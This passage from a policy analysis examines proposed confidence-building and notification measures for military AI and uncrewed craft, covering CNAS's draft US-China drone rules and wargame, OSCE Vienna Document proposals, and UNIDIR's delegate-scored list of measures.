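Some of the draft measures fit the division better than others:

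| Measure | Step | Type of measure | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing safety rules extended to uncrewed craft | Declaration, then minimal amendments | Encounter rule | Movement and signals |
| Working radio frequencies | Fuller agreement | Information for use in encounters | Whether anyone responds |
| No blinding of sensors or interference with control links | Fuller agreement | Encounter rule | Some interference, though a fault can look similar |
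| Safe flying near other aircraft | Fuller agreement | Encounter rule | Flight path |
| Areas for unarmed craft only | Fuller agreement | Limit on deployment, with an announcement | Visible weapons on some craft |
| Message that a craft is out of control | Fuller agreement | Incident notice | That the message arrived, but hardly whether it is true |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft | Fuller agreement | Permanent limit | Very little |

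The nuclear ban is the oddest of the rules because Shugart makes it the only commitment that neither side may suspend, even though neither can check whether the other is complying. Perhaps both governments would keep it anyway, since neither gains much from putting a nuclear weapon on a vessel it might lose. In that case they would be acting on their own interests, and the ban itself would add little reassurance.

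The message about a rogue craft has the opposite weakness, because a government might be tempted to misuse it. It could send a drone too close on purpose, then claim its operators had lost control. The message would still help avoid a fight in the minutes after it arrived, but it would become less believable if used often.

### Testing the rules in a tabletop exercise

CNAS tested a draft of the paper at a workshop in Washington in 2023. According to Founders Pledge, the participants included current and former American officials, active and retired senior officers, diplomatic experts, academics and AI specialists from leading companies. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs the wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, led them through a crisis scenario in the South China Sea.

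The scenario was set in 2030. China was holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands, and the United States sent a carrier strike group to support the Philippines. Both sides had many uncrewed aircraft and vessels in the area, and war seemed close. The organisers divided the participants into groups and asked them how events might unfold, depending on which confidence-building measures the two countries had adopted before the crisis.

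Shugart concluded from the exercise that the measures might not work in a full-blown crisis, because one or both sides might set them aside to apply pressure with uncrewed craft. Shooting down a drone is a stronger signal than a diplomatic protest, but it kills nobody, so leaders on both sides may find it easier to stop there. Shugart calls this a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. In the Black Sea incident, for example, the United States did not respond with force to the loss of its Reaper.

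This finding raises problems for some of the draft rules. If drones help to keep a crisis under control because each side can attack them at little risk, a rule against jamming or blinding them would remove one of the milder options. Militaries would also announce the areas for unarmed drones during a crisis, and the exercise suggested that they might stop following the rules at that point.

Attacking a drone may also be a less reliable intermediate step in escalation than it appears. It works only if the owner treats the loss as minor, and Shugart lists a state's reaction to losing a drone among the things that rivals cannot verify. An armed drone might also fire back at a crewed ship, causing the casualties that the attacker had chosen an uncrewed target to avoid.

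The participants nevertheless thought that the United States and its allies should adopt the measures even if China refused, or agreed and then broke the agreement. Breaking Defense compares this to careful driving, which lowers the risk of an accident even when other drivers are reckless. The comparison is fair for collisions but weaker for deliberate harassment, because a side that follows the rules may be easier to force out of the way.

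The exercise seems to have revealed reasons the drafters had overlooked for abandoning a rule, but a single exercise cannot show how often governments would do so in practice. The groups contained different people, so a calmer outcome in one of them might reflect its members rather than the measures they had. Founders Pledge mentions no Chinese officials or officers among the participants, so the Chinese side's behaviour was probably based on other people's guesses. The scenario also began with war already close, so it could not test Shugart's main argument for the rules, that following them in normal times makes such a crisis less likely.

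The historical record in the CNAS report is better evidence of whether militaries keep their promises. The 1972 agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions between the American and Soviet navies, but Soviet warships still bumped American ones in the 1980s. Chinese warships have come dangerously close to American ships despite the memorandum on encounters. Agreements between India and China did not prevent deadly fighting on their border in 2020, but their limit on guns seems to have held. The soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead, which may have reduced the number of deaths.

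### China's view of verification

China has tended to think that verification favours the stronger side. Some Chinese experts believe that the United States misused arms control inspections to gain an opening into Soviet society. China also tends to want trust before confidence-building measures, which Western governments often see as a way to create trust. It prefers multilateral verification to bilateral arrangements. CNAS draws these points from a 2022 study by the arms control scholar Tong Zhao.

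China has recently sought a larger role in arms control diplomacy. In November 2025 it published its first separate white paper on arms control in two decades. Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* interprets the white paper as part of an effort to appear as a leader in the field. Seeking that role does not necessarily mean that China has become more willing to admit inspectors.

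Most of Shugart's rules need no inspectors, which avoids part of the problem. Shugart suggests working out rules in the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, the forum that produced CUES, and then adapting them for the two countries, much as the 2014 memorandum borrowed from CUES. This multilateral route might also suit Beijing better than a purely bilateral negotiation.

A harder obstacle is that China may not want encounters to feel safe. Shugart thinks that Chinese officials deliberately raise the sense of danger to discourage American operations near their coast, and that they treat military hotlines as a reward for better American behaviour. If so, a rule that made American patrols safer would make this tactic less effective. But Chinese military doctrine also stresses keeping "effective control" of a crisis, which gives the PLA a reason to avoid an accidental war. It could therefore be interested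 in a message about rogue drones, even if it rejected rules that made patrols safer.

### Talks up to late 2026

By autumn 2026 the two militaries were talking regularly again. A crisis communication working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Chinese defence ministry's statement, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), mentions avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation but no specific measures.

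Officers then met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November under the 1998 maritime agreement, the forum that Shugart's minimal amendments would go through. They reviewed how both sides had followed the 2014 encounter rules over the past year, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). They also settled the agenda for the 2027 meetings, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). Neither account mentions uncrewed craft, although the officers could have discussed them privately.

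Talks on AI have developed separately. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to a new round of discussions on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former officials thought these discussions would give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. That may help win support for the talks in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to reveal little. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reported that in September the two sides discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations.

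Presidents Trump and Xi went further at their Washington summit later that month, agreeing to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This is the nearest the two governments have come to a notification arrangement for AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models. But in mid-November, the threshold for sending an alert was unclear, and officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

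After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The understanding he described is much broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which concerned nuclear weapons. He counted it among the main achievements of Trump's trip (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). Neither government has explained how it will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

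A human could be "involved" by approving every shot or merely by ordering a drone to patrol, and a foreign ship could not tell which had happened. It is also unclear whom a government would call if one of its autonomous vessels stopped following commands in the South China Sea. The planned AI channel seems to concern failures of AI models, and the naval talks are based on agreements that mostly do not cover uncrewed vessels.

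## Proposals to extend the Vienna Document to military AI

European states could build a notification system for military AI on the Vienna Document, under which they already exchange defence plans, name contact points for incidents and send each other data over a dedicated network. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre but writes in a personal capacity, has reviewed the document's chapters and identified the provisions that states could apply to AI. His list covers budgets, accidents and demonstrations of new weapons, but not advance notice of exercises or deployments.

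The Vienna Document does not cover military AI, and Miotto does not expect the OSCE's members to amend it soon. He therefore recommends voluntary measures modelled on it. States outside the OSCE could copy these measures, which concern AI in equipment the document already lists, such as tanks, armoured vehicles and combat aircraft. They would not apply to the uncrewed vessels in Shugart's draft rules, because the document does not cover warships.

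### Following the hardware

Miotto expects states to keep their software secret, so he concludes that the measures should cover the machines that carry it and where states send them. In his example of the AI-navigated drone at a border, the state that sent it could tell its neighbours why the drone is there without revealing any code.

The example is also a good test of his recommendations, because each of them should leave the neighbours better informed about that drone.

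### Budgets, plans and doctrine

Under Chapter II of the Vienna Document, states tell each other how they intend to equip, train and organise their forces in the medium to long term. They list major purchases under way or about to start. If they have the figures, they also estimate research and development spending for the last two of the next five years. Miotto suggests that states voluntarily add their AI budgets, AI research, AI-equipped weapons and any new doctrine for using them.

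Any member may ask another to clarify what it has reported. Members could also discuss AI at their annual meeting on how the Vienna Document is working, or at the High-Level Military Doctrine Seminar, which brings together chiefs of defence, diplomats and academics. The document encourages such seminars but does not set their frequency.

Spending on AI would be hard to compare between countries. A government that buys a tank with navigation software could report the price of the tank, the price of the software or nothing, depending on what it counts as AI. Doctrine may be more informative, since a state could explain what it plans to use AI for.

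If the drone's owner had reported two years earlier that it was buying forty such aircraft to watch its borders, its neighbours would be less surprised to see one. They still would not know why it was flying that week, or why ten had appeared where there was usually one.

### Accidents

In a second version of the example, the drone's navigation fails and it crosses into a rival's airspace. Miotto proposes that states use the Vienna Document's existing procedure for hazardous military incidents, through which their contact points could give technical and political explanations. States outside the OSCE could set up hotlines for the same purpose.

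Unlike Marijan's proposal for reporting mishaps, this procedure makes clear that the state whose forces are involved should send the message. Any affected state may also ask for clarification.

Miotto also wants states to build a shared record of incidents. They could report incidents over the OSCE Communications Network, which already carries their Vienna Document data. Each report would give the location, the type of weapon or equipment and the nature of the incident, such as an airspace violation or a misidentified target. This format is better suited than Qi's template to reporting a stray aircraft, but it omits whether the operators can still recall it.

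By his own argument, many of these reports would probably never arrive. If states are unwilling to admit the limits of their military AI, they are unlikely to tell dozens of other governments that it mistook one target for another. An airspace violation is easier to report because the neighbour has probably seen it on radar. The record could therefore consist mostly of incidents that other states already knew about, with few of the failures they would learn most from.

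### Demonstrations of new weapons

Chapter IV requires a state that deploys a new type of major weapon or equipment to demonstrate it to all the other members. Miotto would apply this to equipment with built-in AI. A state might show an armoured vehicle that plans its own route and adjusts it on the way, and explain which shortcomings of the older model this overcomes. It would not have to share the algorithm or the training data.

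States may be more willing to give demonstrations than to share other information, because a demonstration lets them show off. Miotto notes that states are unlikely to demonstrate their cyber capabilities, but thinks a government might want even its adversaries to see a self-driving vehicle. This difference is plausible, because a method of breaking into a network loses much of its value once the network's owner has seen it, whereas an armoured vehicle remains useful.

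A state that wants to impress its visitors will demonstrate the vehicle in conditions where it works, so they will learn little about how it fails. A government that gives an old vehicle new software can also argue that the vehicle is not a new type and so requires no demonstration. Even a thorough demonstration happens only once, perhaps years before the vehicle appears near a border.

### Exercises and deployments

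Miotto sets aside the Vienna Document's rules on observing military activities, because states would probably find them too sensitive and intrusive. He gives prior notification of exercises as a standard example of a confidence-building measure, and cites research that found like-minded states are more open to announcing their cyber exercises to each other. But he does not recommend that states announce exercises or deployments that involve AI, and he does not explain why.

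He may have thought the existing rules were sufficient because an exercise with 250 tanks requires notice whatever software the tanks run. But the notification form has no space to say which vehicles operate autonomously, and an air exercise using only AI-navigated drones requires no notice.

The omission is odd given the rest of Miotto's argument. If the neighbours mainly want to know why the drone is at the border, the obvious measure is to tell them in advance that it is coming and why. The closest thing in the Vienna Document is the procedure for questioning unusual military activity, which he does not take up either.

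### A register of autonomous weapons

Four years earlier, Naomi Egel, then a doctoral student at Cornell University, proposed more intrusive measures in *Reducing Military Risks through OSCE Instruments* (2021), an essay that won second prize in a competition run by the OSCE and a Hamburg peace research institute. She asked each state to list its autonomous weapons in a separate register. The Vienna Document already requires states to report new types of major weapons, with numbers, in their annual returns, but it does not distinguish autonomous weapons from manually operated ones.

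The register would cover weapons that perform some of their functions without an operator, including armed drones, air defences and the systems that protect armoured vehicles from incoming missiles. Egel cites a 2017 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that found 381 types in open sources alone, so the register could be long. Her examples are kinds of weapon, and she does not specify whether states would also have to report how many of each they own. They would not have to report where the weapons are or when they move.

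She also wants states to explain which functions are autonomous, such as navigation, choosing targets or deciding to fire, and whether a human must approve each decision or can only override it. They would share their doctrine too, such as a rule that machines may select buildings as targets but not people. A neighbour would learn more about a drone's likely behaviour from this than from Miotto's budget figures, but CNAS considered most of these facts impossible for other states to check.

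To support these claims, Egel would let foreign officers visit sites, watch training with autonomous weapons and see how operators intervene. An invitation to watch training has to give a date and place, so this is the closest either author comes to proposing advance notice. Visitors would learn that operators can take control, but not whether they would in combat. A system that keeps learning could also change after the visit, and Egel describes some learning systems as inherently unpredictable.

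| Proposal | What a state would disclose | When |
|---|---|---|
| Miotto, defence planning | AI budgets, research, equipment and doctrine | With its regular defence-planning data |
| Miotto, incidents | What happened, where, and with what equipment | After the incident |
| Miotto, demonstrations | What a new AI-equipped system can do | When it deploys a new type |
| Egel, register | Types of autonomous weapon it possesses | Open |
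| Egel, control and doctrine | Which functions are autonomous, how humans intervene, limits on use | Open |
| Egel, visits and observation | Training with autonomous weapons | By arrangement with the visitors |

Egel thought the Vienna Document had accustomed OSCE members to visits. Miotto, writing after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, considered observation too intrusive to recommend. The war probably explains much of the difference, since both otherwise borrow from the document for similar reasons.

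### The OSCE's cyber measures

Egel suggested that states could add her measures to the Vienna Document or adopt them separately, as they had done for cyber security. Between 2013 and 2016, the OSCE's members agreed on sixteen voluntary cyber measures, from exchanging doctrines and strategies to reporting vulnerabilities. Egel takes this as evidence that tension between the United States and Russia need not prevent an agreement. Members adopted the final set in March 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea, which supports her view, but the cyber agreement is weaker evidence for what they could agree on now.

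The cyber measures also suggest which AI proposals states would accept in a negotiation. According to the research Miotto cites, even rivals are likely to exchange information on their cyber doctrines and how they organise their cyber forces. Notice and observation of cyber exercises are realistic mainly between friendly states. If military AI follows the same pattern, Russia and NATO members might one day tell each other about their AI doctrine but would be much less likely to announce a drone exercise.

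Sofia Romansky of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies is more hopeful, arguing in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that sharing information can build trust without verification if it focuses on how states behave. She also proposes an oversight body for military AI, which UNIDIR would help form. The body could eventually arrange outside audits and common testing methods. In the short term, she expects it to provide expertise and assurance and to spread norms, roles that do not include receiving notices of deployments.

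Romansky's model is the EU AI Act, which does not apply to systems developed exclusively for military use. The act sorts AI systems into four risk levels and places heavier duties on riskier ones. She thinks talks on military AI could use a similar approach to decide which systems to prohibit and which to allow under conditions.

Risk levels could also set the threshold that a notification duty for AI lacks. States might have to report an autonomous weapon near a border but not the software that schedules supply trucks. However, each government would classify its own systems. The EU act lets authorities demand developers' documentation, but no authority has that power over armies.

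### Discussions at the OSCE

The OSCE discussed military AI before the invasion, though mostly in general terms. In July 2019 its Parliamentary Assembly, whose members are national legislators and cannot bind their governments, adopted the *Luxembourg Declaration and Resolutions*. The document urged governments to support talks on a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and called on parliaments not to use AI where it "may carry risks", a standard that would rule out most uses. Its chapter on security did not suggest notices or data exchanges for military AI.

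Governments took up the subject in the Forum for Security Co-operation, the OSCE body that deals with military matters. In September 2020, when Germany chaired it, the Forum discussed trends in military technology with a German disarmament official and a researcher from the Bundeswehr University in Munich, according to the OSCE's *955th Plenary Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2020). In the *EU Statement on new technologies* (2020), EU members noted that new weapons may change how states perceive threats. They supported a substantial modernisation of the Vienna Document but did not say what it should require for AI.

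Armenia chaired another discussion in May 2021, half a year after losing a war in which drones played a large part. The speakers came from UNIDIR, the Armenian defence ministry and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre said that the OSCE had better tools than other organisations for reducing uncertainty between its members (OSCE, 2021). The *EU Statement on challenges of new generation warfare* (2021) largely repeated EU members' position from the previous year and encouraged states to review the legality of new weapons.

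In both statements, the EU welcomed voluntary briefings in the Forum but insisted that they could not replace mandatory reporting. Miotto now thinks only voluntary measures are possible. He reports that the talks in this period covered whether to update the Vienna Document for military AI, but they did not change the text. An update became much less likely after the invasion. In May 2025, Britain told the Forum that better implementation of arms control and confidence-building measures was "impossible" while Russia violated the OSCE's founding principles, according to the UK government's *UK reaffirms support for Ukraine, tightens sanctions on Russia and urges ceasefire*.

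Miotto wrote that the Forum had not discussed military AI recently, but it returned to the subject on 26 February 2025, under Spain's chairmanship. About twenty delegations spoke on the "responsible military use of new and emerging technologies". The official journal of the meeting, the OSCE's *1099th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2025), records no decision.

EU members now placed less emphasis on the Vienna Document. The European Union's *EU Statement on Responsible Military Use of New and Emerging Technologies* (2025) does not mention it and refers instead to the OSCE's code of conduct on military matters, which requires states to guard against the accidental or unauthorised use of military means. The EU supported common principles and the exchange of good practice, neither of which would involve informing neighbouring states about a particular drone. The Delegation of Armenia (2025) wanted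 the Forum to keep the subject high on its agenda.

Russia opposed further discussion of the subject. In *Statement by Ms. Iulia Zhdanova*, Zhdanova (2025), acting head of the Russian delegation, said that new military technologies had "absolutely no relevance" for the Forum. She argued that the OSCE lacked the expertise and that UN bodies and the experts' group on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva were already dealing with the issue. She also suspected European countries of wanting to impose their own principles on the Geneva talks. She said that one discussion was enough and that any attempt to put the subject back on the agenda would have "no chance of gaining consensus".

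That is close to an advance veto, because the OSCE takes decisions by consensus. Drones came up at the meeting, but mostly in accusations. EU members condemned Russia's use of new technologies in Ukraine, and Zhdanova accused Ukraine of using drones against civilians and nuclear power plants.

The OSCE discussed AI more often in 2026, but mainly outside its military forum. Switzerland, which chaired the organisation, made "anticipating technologies" one of its priorities. It hosted a conference in Geneva in May and a two-day forum in Prague in September. The OSCE (2026) described the Prague meeting as part of its economic and environmental work, with water, energy and economic governance among the topics. A senior Swiss official noted that the members had at least agreed to hold the Prague meeting.

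The Parliamentary Assembly's special representative on AI, the Italian legislator Federica Onori, began the year by mapping the organisation's AI activities (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, *OSCE PA Special Representative on Artificial Intelligence advances co-operation on AI governance*, 2026). In February the Assembly heard that AI was already affecting targeting and military decisions in the war in Ukraine (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, 2026). Britain was due to chair the Forum for Security Co-operation from September. The UK government's *OSCE remains vital to tell truths and hold each other to account* (2026) lists its priorities as supporting Ukraine and the OSCE's principles, holding Russia to account and promoting responsible security management, but does not include AI.

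### Going ahead without Russia

While the Vienna Document is blocked, willing states could adopt the measures on their own. Miotto concedes that current talks on military AI mainly involve like-minded countries, but hopes they will prepare the way for wider talks when relations improve.

A small group could settle what counts as an AI incident, agree on a form and find out which details an officer can supply within minutes. Allies also need to avoid shooting down each other's stray drones. But the group would not include Russia, and Latvia and Estonia would much rather know what a Russian drone was doing near their borders. Latvia has little reason to fear an Estonian drone, and a fuller account of Estonia's AI budget would barely change that.

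States could instead send their notices to everyone, including Russia, without waiting for Russia to do the same. Britain already does something like this with ordinary exercises. In July 2025 the UK government said in *The importance of dialogue even during crisis* that it had voluntarily briefed the Forum on exercises both above and below the notification thresholds. In such a briefing, a government could add a sentence about the autonomous systems taking part without needing any other member to agree.

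The drawback is that Russia would learn something about other countries' forces and give nothing in return. EU members stressed reciprocity in 2020 and 2021, so they may be reluctant to accept this. A one-sided notice could still address part of the danger. If Estonia announced that it would fly AI-navigated drones along its border for a week, Russian officers who believed the notice would have less reason to mistake the drones for an attack. Estonian officers who saw a Russian drone would still have to guess whether it was attacking, because Russia would have given no notice.

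## UNIDIR's list of measures and how states scored it

In 2025 Russia told the OSCE that military AI was a matter for UN bodies. By then UNIDIR had finished a project on confidence-building measures for AI. UNIDIR is an autonomous research institute, so its reports do not state UN policy, but it can bring together diplomats from every region and ask them what would be politically acceptable. In May 2024 it asked a group of them to score ten suggested measures, none of which was advance notice of exercises or deployments.

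### From the framing paper to the list

In the framing paper of December 2022, Puscas planned first to survey the risks and then to talk with governments and others about measures that might reduce them. Puscas planned to concentrate on military uses because researchers had done more work on the safety of civilian AI. States could start with a narrow agreement, for instance on limiting AI in nuclear operations, and add others as trust grew. Puscas also presented Horowitz and Scharre's autonomous incidents agreement, including its clause on sharing information about deployments, as a possible model.

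*AI and International Security*, Puscas's survey of the risks, came out in October 2023 and sorted them into two groups. The first group comes from the technology and the people using it, and includes unexpected failures, cyberattacks on AI systems and operators who trust a system too much. The second concerns relations between states, and consists of miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons. Risks in the first group can lead to those in the second, as when a fragile system malfunctions and a rival mistakes the result for a deliberate act. A notice could help in that situation, but Puscas left discussion of specific measures to the second phase.

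By the final report, in July 2024, the subject had grown to cover AI in international security generally, including civilian research and deliberate misuse. This may partly explain why advance notice no longer appeared. Notice suits an activity that an armed force carries out at a known time and place, and much of the wider subject involves no such activity.

### Where notification fits among existing measures

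Before suggesting measures for AI, Puscas classified those that states already use in other fields. Transparency measures include exchanges of information, notifications and visits. Cooperation measures include contact points, consultations and training for states with less expertise. Puscas says both types cover actions to take, while constraint measures cover actions to avoid, such as holding very large exercises too often.

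Notifications are a separate item under transparency in UNIDIR's list, and all the examples given come from outer space. A UN expert group recommended in 2013 that states give notice of manoeuvres that could endanger other spacecraft, risky uncontrolled re-entries, emergencies and deliberate break-ups of objects in orbit. Each is a distinct event, so it is fairly clear when states should give notice.

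Puscas notes that a measure encouraging states to announce troop movements also discourages unannounced ones, but counts it as a constraint only if states worded it as a limit. Similarly, a navy that promises to announce its autonomous drone patrols gives up the chance to send one by surprise, which may be why a government would resist a notification measure that seems to have no downside.

Puscas knew that advance notice was an option. The report summarises the UN's repository of military confidence-building measures, which gives advance notification as an example in the first of its five categories, under troop movements and exercises. It also cites the UN Disarmament Commission's 2017 recommendation of "advance notification of major military manoeuvres".

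### The ten measures

Puscas offered the list to prompt thinking and said it did not necessarily reflect UNIDIR's position. Six of the measures are only loosely related to notification. Governments could write national AI strategies, hold expert talks on AI safety standards, support civilian safety research, agree limits on particular uses of AI, work to prevent misuse and proliferation, or set up a UN group of governmental experts on confidence-building measures for AI. The other four would give states more information about each other's armed forces.

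The most promising of these is regular talks between militaries about doctrine and rules of engagement. Officers would meet at an agreed interval, perhaps every year, to work through scenarios in which autonomous systems might cause an escalation, and then share the results within their own forces. For example, officers from two neighbouring countries could discuss what each would do if the other's drone crossed the border and nobody answered the radio. That would help a duty officer interpret such an event, but it wouldn't give the officer advance notice of a planned drone flight along the border.

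A code of conduct for autonomous weapons could set "rules of the road", red lines for deployment and ways to avoid unintended escalation. It could also require notice of dangerous actions, as the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement does, but Puscas does not suggest this requirement.

States could also publish general information about their legal reviews, in which they check whether a new weapon complies with international law. They would describe the steps and the departments involved but keep sensitive details secret. A neighbouring state would learn that lawyers had examined a type of drone before the air force used it, but not where the drones were or what the air force was about to do with them.

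The last of the four is sharing good practice in testing AI. If a government has explained how it looks for malfunctions, its later notice that a drone malfunctioned could be easier to believe. However, states would publish only general lessons, which need not include test results for that drone.

Puscas reproduces a useful test from the 2013 space experts. For each measure, they asked what it is, why it is worth doing, who should carry it out, when and how. They then asked how others could confirm each point. Most of the ten measures don't specify when they should happen. The military talks come closest, with a suggested yearly meeting. An advance notice would have to cover all five questions.

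Puscas does not explain why the list leaves out exercises and deployments, but the report warns that existing measures may be of limited use as templates for AI because the technology is complex and has many uses. Puscas mentions incident reporting as a possible single-purpose measure and as a topic for unofficial expert exchanges, but delegates did not score it separately.

### How delegates scored the list

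The closed-door workshop took place at the end of May 2024, with delegates from all the UN's regional groups. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. They scored the list twice on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (high), once for "acceptability", meaning how politically acceptable and feasible a measure would be, and once for "impact", meaning how much good it would do. Six of the measures came in two versions, so there were sixteen options.

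| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice on writing strategies | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Expert exchanges on AI safety terms and standards | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| New international mechanism on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Publish information on legal reviews | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Fund training for legal reviewers | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Military talks on escalation scenarios | 3.4 | 3.5 |
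| Military talks on uses other than weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Support civilian research on AI safety | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Unofficial exchanges between scientists and academics | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Agreements on particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Share good practice in testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Strengthen national controls against proliferation | 3.3 | 3.3 |
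| International expert work on proliferation and misuse | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| New UN expert group on confidence-building measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates gave fourteen of the sixteen options an average score of at least 3.0, or "moderate", for acceptability, and fourteen reached that score for impact. National strategies were the most acceptable, probably because a government can write one without negotiating with anyone. Puscas suggests that delegates saw few political drawbacks in them but expected them to do somewhat less to build confidence between states.

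Agreements on particular high-risk uses scored highest for impact, at 3.6, but only 3.2 for acceptability. Puscas thinks the difference may come from the commitment involved, since such an agreement could be a politically binding document. Military talks, which deal with similar dangers but require only discussion, scored well for both impact and acceptability.

Delegates also seem to have preferred measures for helping each other over measures for sharing information. Funding for legal reviewers scored higher on both acceptability and impact than publishing information about legal reviews. The code of conduct got middling scores. Puscas connects this to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, where some governments want a treaty and may fear that a voluntary code would weaken their case.

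The new UN expert group scored lowest on both counts. Puscas warns against treating this as a rejection of the subject, because delegates were worried about duplicating other talks and burdening small delegations. One participant wanted to avoid "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". Some delegates still scored a new international mechanism on AI safety highly.

UNIDIR did not ask delegates about a duty to announce drone exercises. They might have treated it much like the agreements on high-risk uses, as valuable but harder to accept, because it would require more of a government than a yearly conversation about scenarios.

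### Why small differences mean little

Puscas describes the scores as illustrative of one consultation and says that a larger group might have produced different results. The report does not say how many delegates voted. If there were twenty, two delegates each scoring a measure one step higher would raise its average by 0.1, the whole difference between the two kinds of military talks. The 1.2-point gap in acceptability between national strategies and the new expert group is much less likely to result from a few votes.

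Averages can also hide disagreement. A score of 3.0 could mean that everyone chose "moderate", or that half chose "low" and half chose "high". The difference matters for a notification scheme, because the states that chose "low" might be the ones whose drones worry their neighbours. A country with no military drones counts for as much in the average as a country with thousands. Because the workshop was confidential, outsiders can't tell how any state voted.

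The question was also easy for delegates to answer, because they scored short descriptions that included no form to fill in or deadline to meet, and their answers did not commit their governments. Some said that most of the measures were desirable in theory and that their scores reflected what seemed feasible at the time.

Participants also raised the possibility of measures that were not on the list, such as incident reporting or a mechanism for signalling that a system was behaving unexpectedly. The signalling mechanism resembles the message in Shugart's draft rules for a craft whose operators have lost control.

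Participants also worried that there was no agreed definition of "AI". Others replied that states had developed confidence-building measures for space without defining a space weapon. Those measures can work without a definition because a state can announce a launch without saying whether the payload is a weapon. Notices for military AI could similarly avoid the need to define AI if they covered all uncrewed craft, as Shugart's rules do.

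### What happened to earlier reporting schemes

Most of the measures delegates liked depend on governments reporting honestly about themselves. At an internal workshop that Puscas summarises, UNIDIR's specialists in other fields explained that experience with such reporting is mixed.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have forms for declaring their research centres, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine factories, but they have returned these forms rarely and inconsistently. Some countries lack trained staff, but the specialists considered unwillingness to report the bigger and more persistent problem.

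The forms that governments do submit can also damage trust. Some governments report no major changes while their biotechnology industries are advancing quickly, and others contradict public information. The cause may be haste or poor coordination between agencies, but the result can look like concealment. The same could easily happen with military AI. If a defence ministry reported that all its border drones were remotely piloted while the manufacturer was advertising their autonomous navigation, its neighbours would be less inclined to believe its next notice, even if the ministry had only used an old list.

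A missing advance notice is also harder to spot than a missing yearly report, because the report is due every year. If a government sends no notice of a drone exercise, other states can't tell whether it held no exercise or held one without announcing it, unless they happen to detect the drones.

Critics of the biological forms have also warned that science could overtake them, which would probably happen faster with AI.

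States rely on self-reporting even more in cyber security, because it is hard to see what others are doing. The UN has had some success with practical arrangements in this field. Its working group proposed a global directory of contact points and tabletop exercises to practise using it. Similar exercises would be valuable for AI incidents, because they could reveal a wrong telephone number before a drone crosses a border and someone needs to call. Some technical specialists were less impressed by the cyber measures and thought that diplomats were relabelling existing standards.

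Governments spent a long time trying to agree on how to carry out their measures for outer space while protecting military secrets, and the process stalled. Commercial operators, who had investments to protect, began to define good practice themselves. AI companies could do the same for testing and perhaps for reporting faults, but they can't announce military deployments such as naval patrols.

UNIDIR's specialists observed that states come to expect compliance even with voluntary promises, and react sternly when another state abruptly drops an old practice. Regular notices could therefore become more informative over time. If a country had announced every drone patrol for ten years, its first unannounced patrol would attract immediate attention.

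But the practice has to last that long. Measures tend to lose participants when they stand alone, according to the UN Secretary-General's report *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026). The Board's example was the UN report on military spending, for which participation has fluctuated. Measures also weaken when the agreement behind them collapses. A separate AI notice might soon be forgotten, but one attached to the Vienna Document would share that agreement's troubles.

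### The 2025 road map

UNIDIR recommended advance notice in July 2025, a year after Puscas's list. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) suggested "notification regimes for certain AI-enabled exercises or deployments" to avoid misinterpretation. Puscas was one of its six authors. The same passage proposes voluntary information exchanges, joint groups of military experts on safety, and a mechanism for reporting incidents and near-misses. Persi Paoli and colleagues repeated this wording in UNIDIR's submission to the UN that year, so the idea is formally before governments.

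The measure does not specify a threshold, lead time, content or recipients for notifications. It also leaves the word "certain" undefined, so a government could decide that none of its own exercises qualified.

The road map also describes how countries disagree about what counts as military, which would make a notification threshold harder to draft. Some use their armed forces for policing, border control and disaster relief, while others keep them almost entirely for defence. If a notification duty covered "military deployments", one country might have to announce a border drone because its army flew it, while its neighbour's police flew the same model without telling anyone. Persi Paoli and colleagues treat this diversity as useful context for negotiations and want any framework to be flexible. It would be simpler to require notice based on the type of aircraft and its distance from the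 border, regardless of who operates it.

The recommendation is part of a plan for a new UN process on military AI, although a new UN expert group was the least popular option in the 2024 survey. Persi Paoli and colleagues say that states could carry out each action separately, and they encourage regional organisations to develop their own measures. Neighbouring states could therefore announce drone exercises to each other without waiting for the UN.

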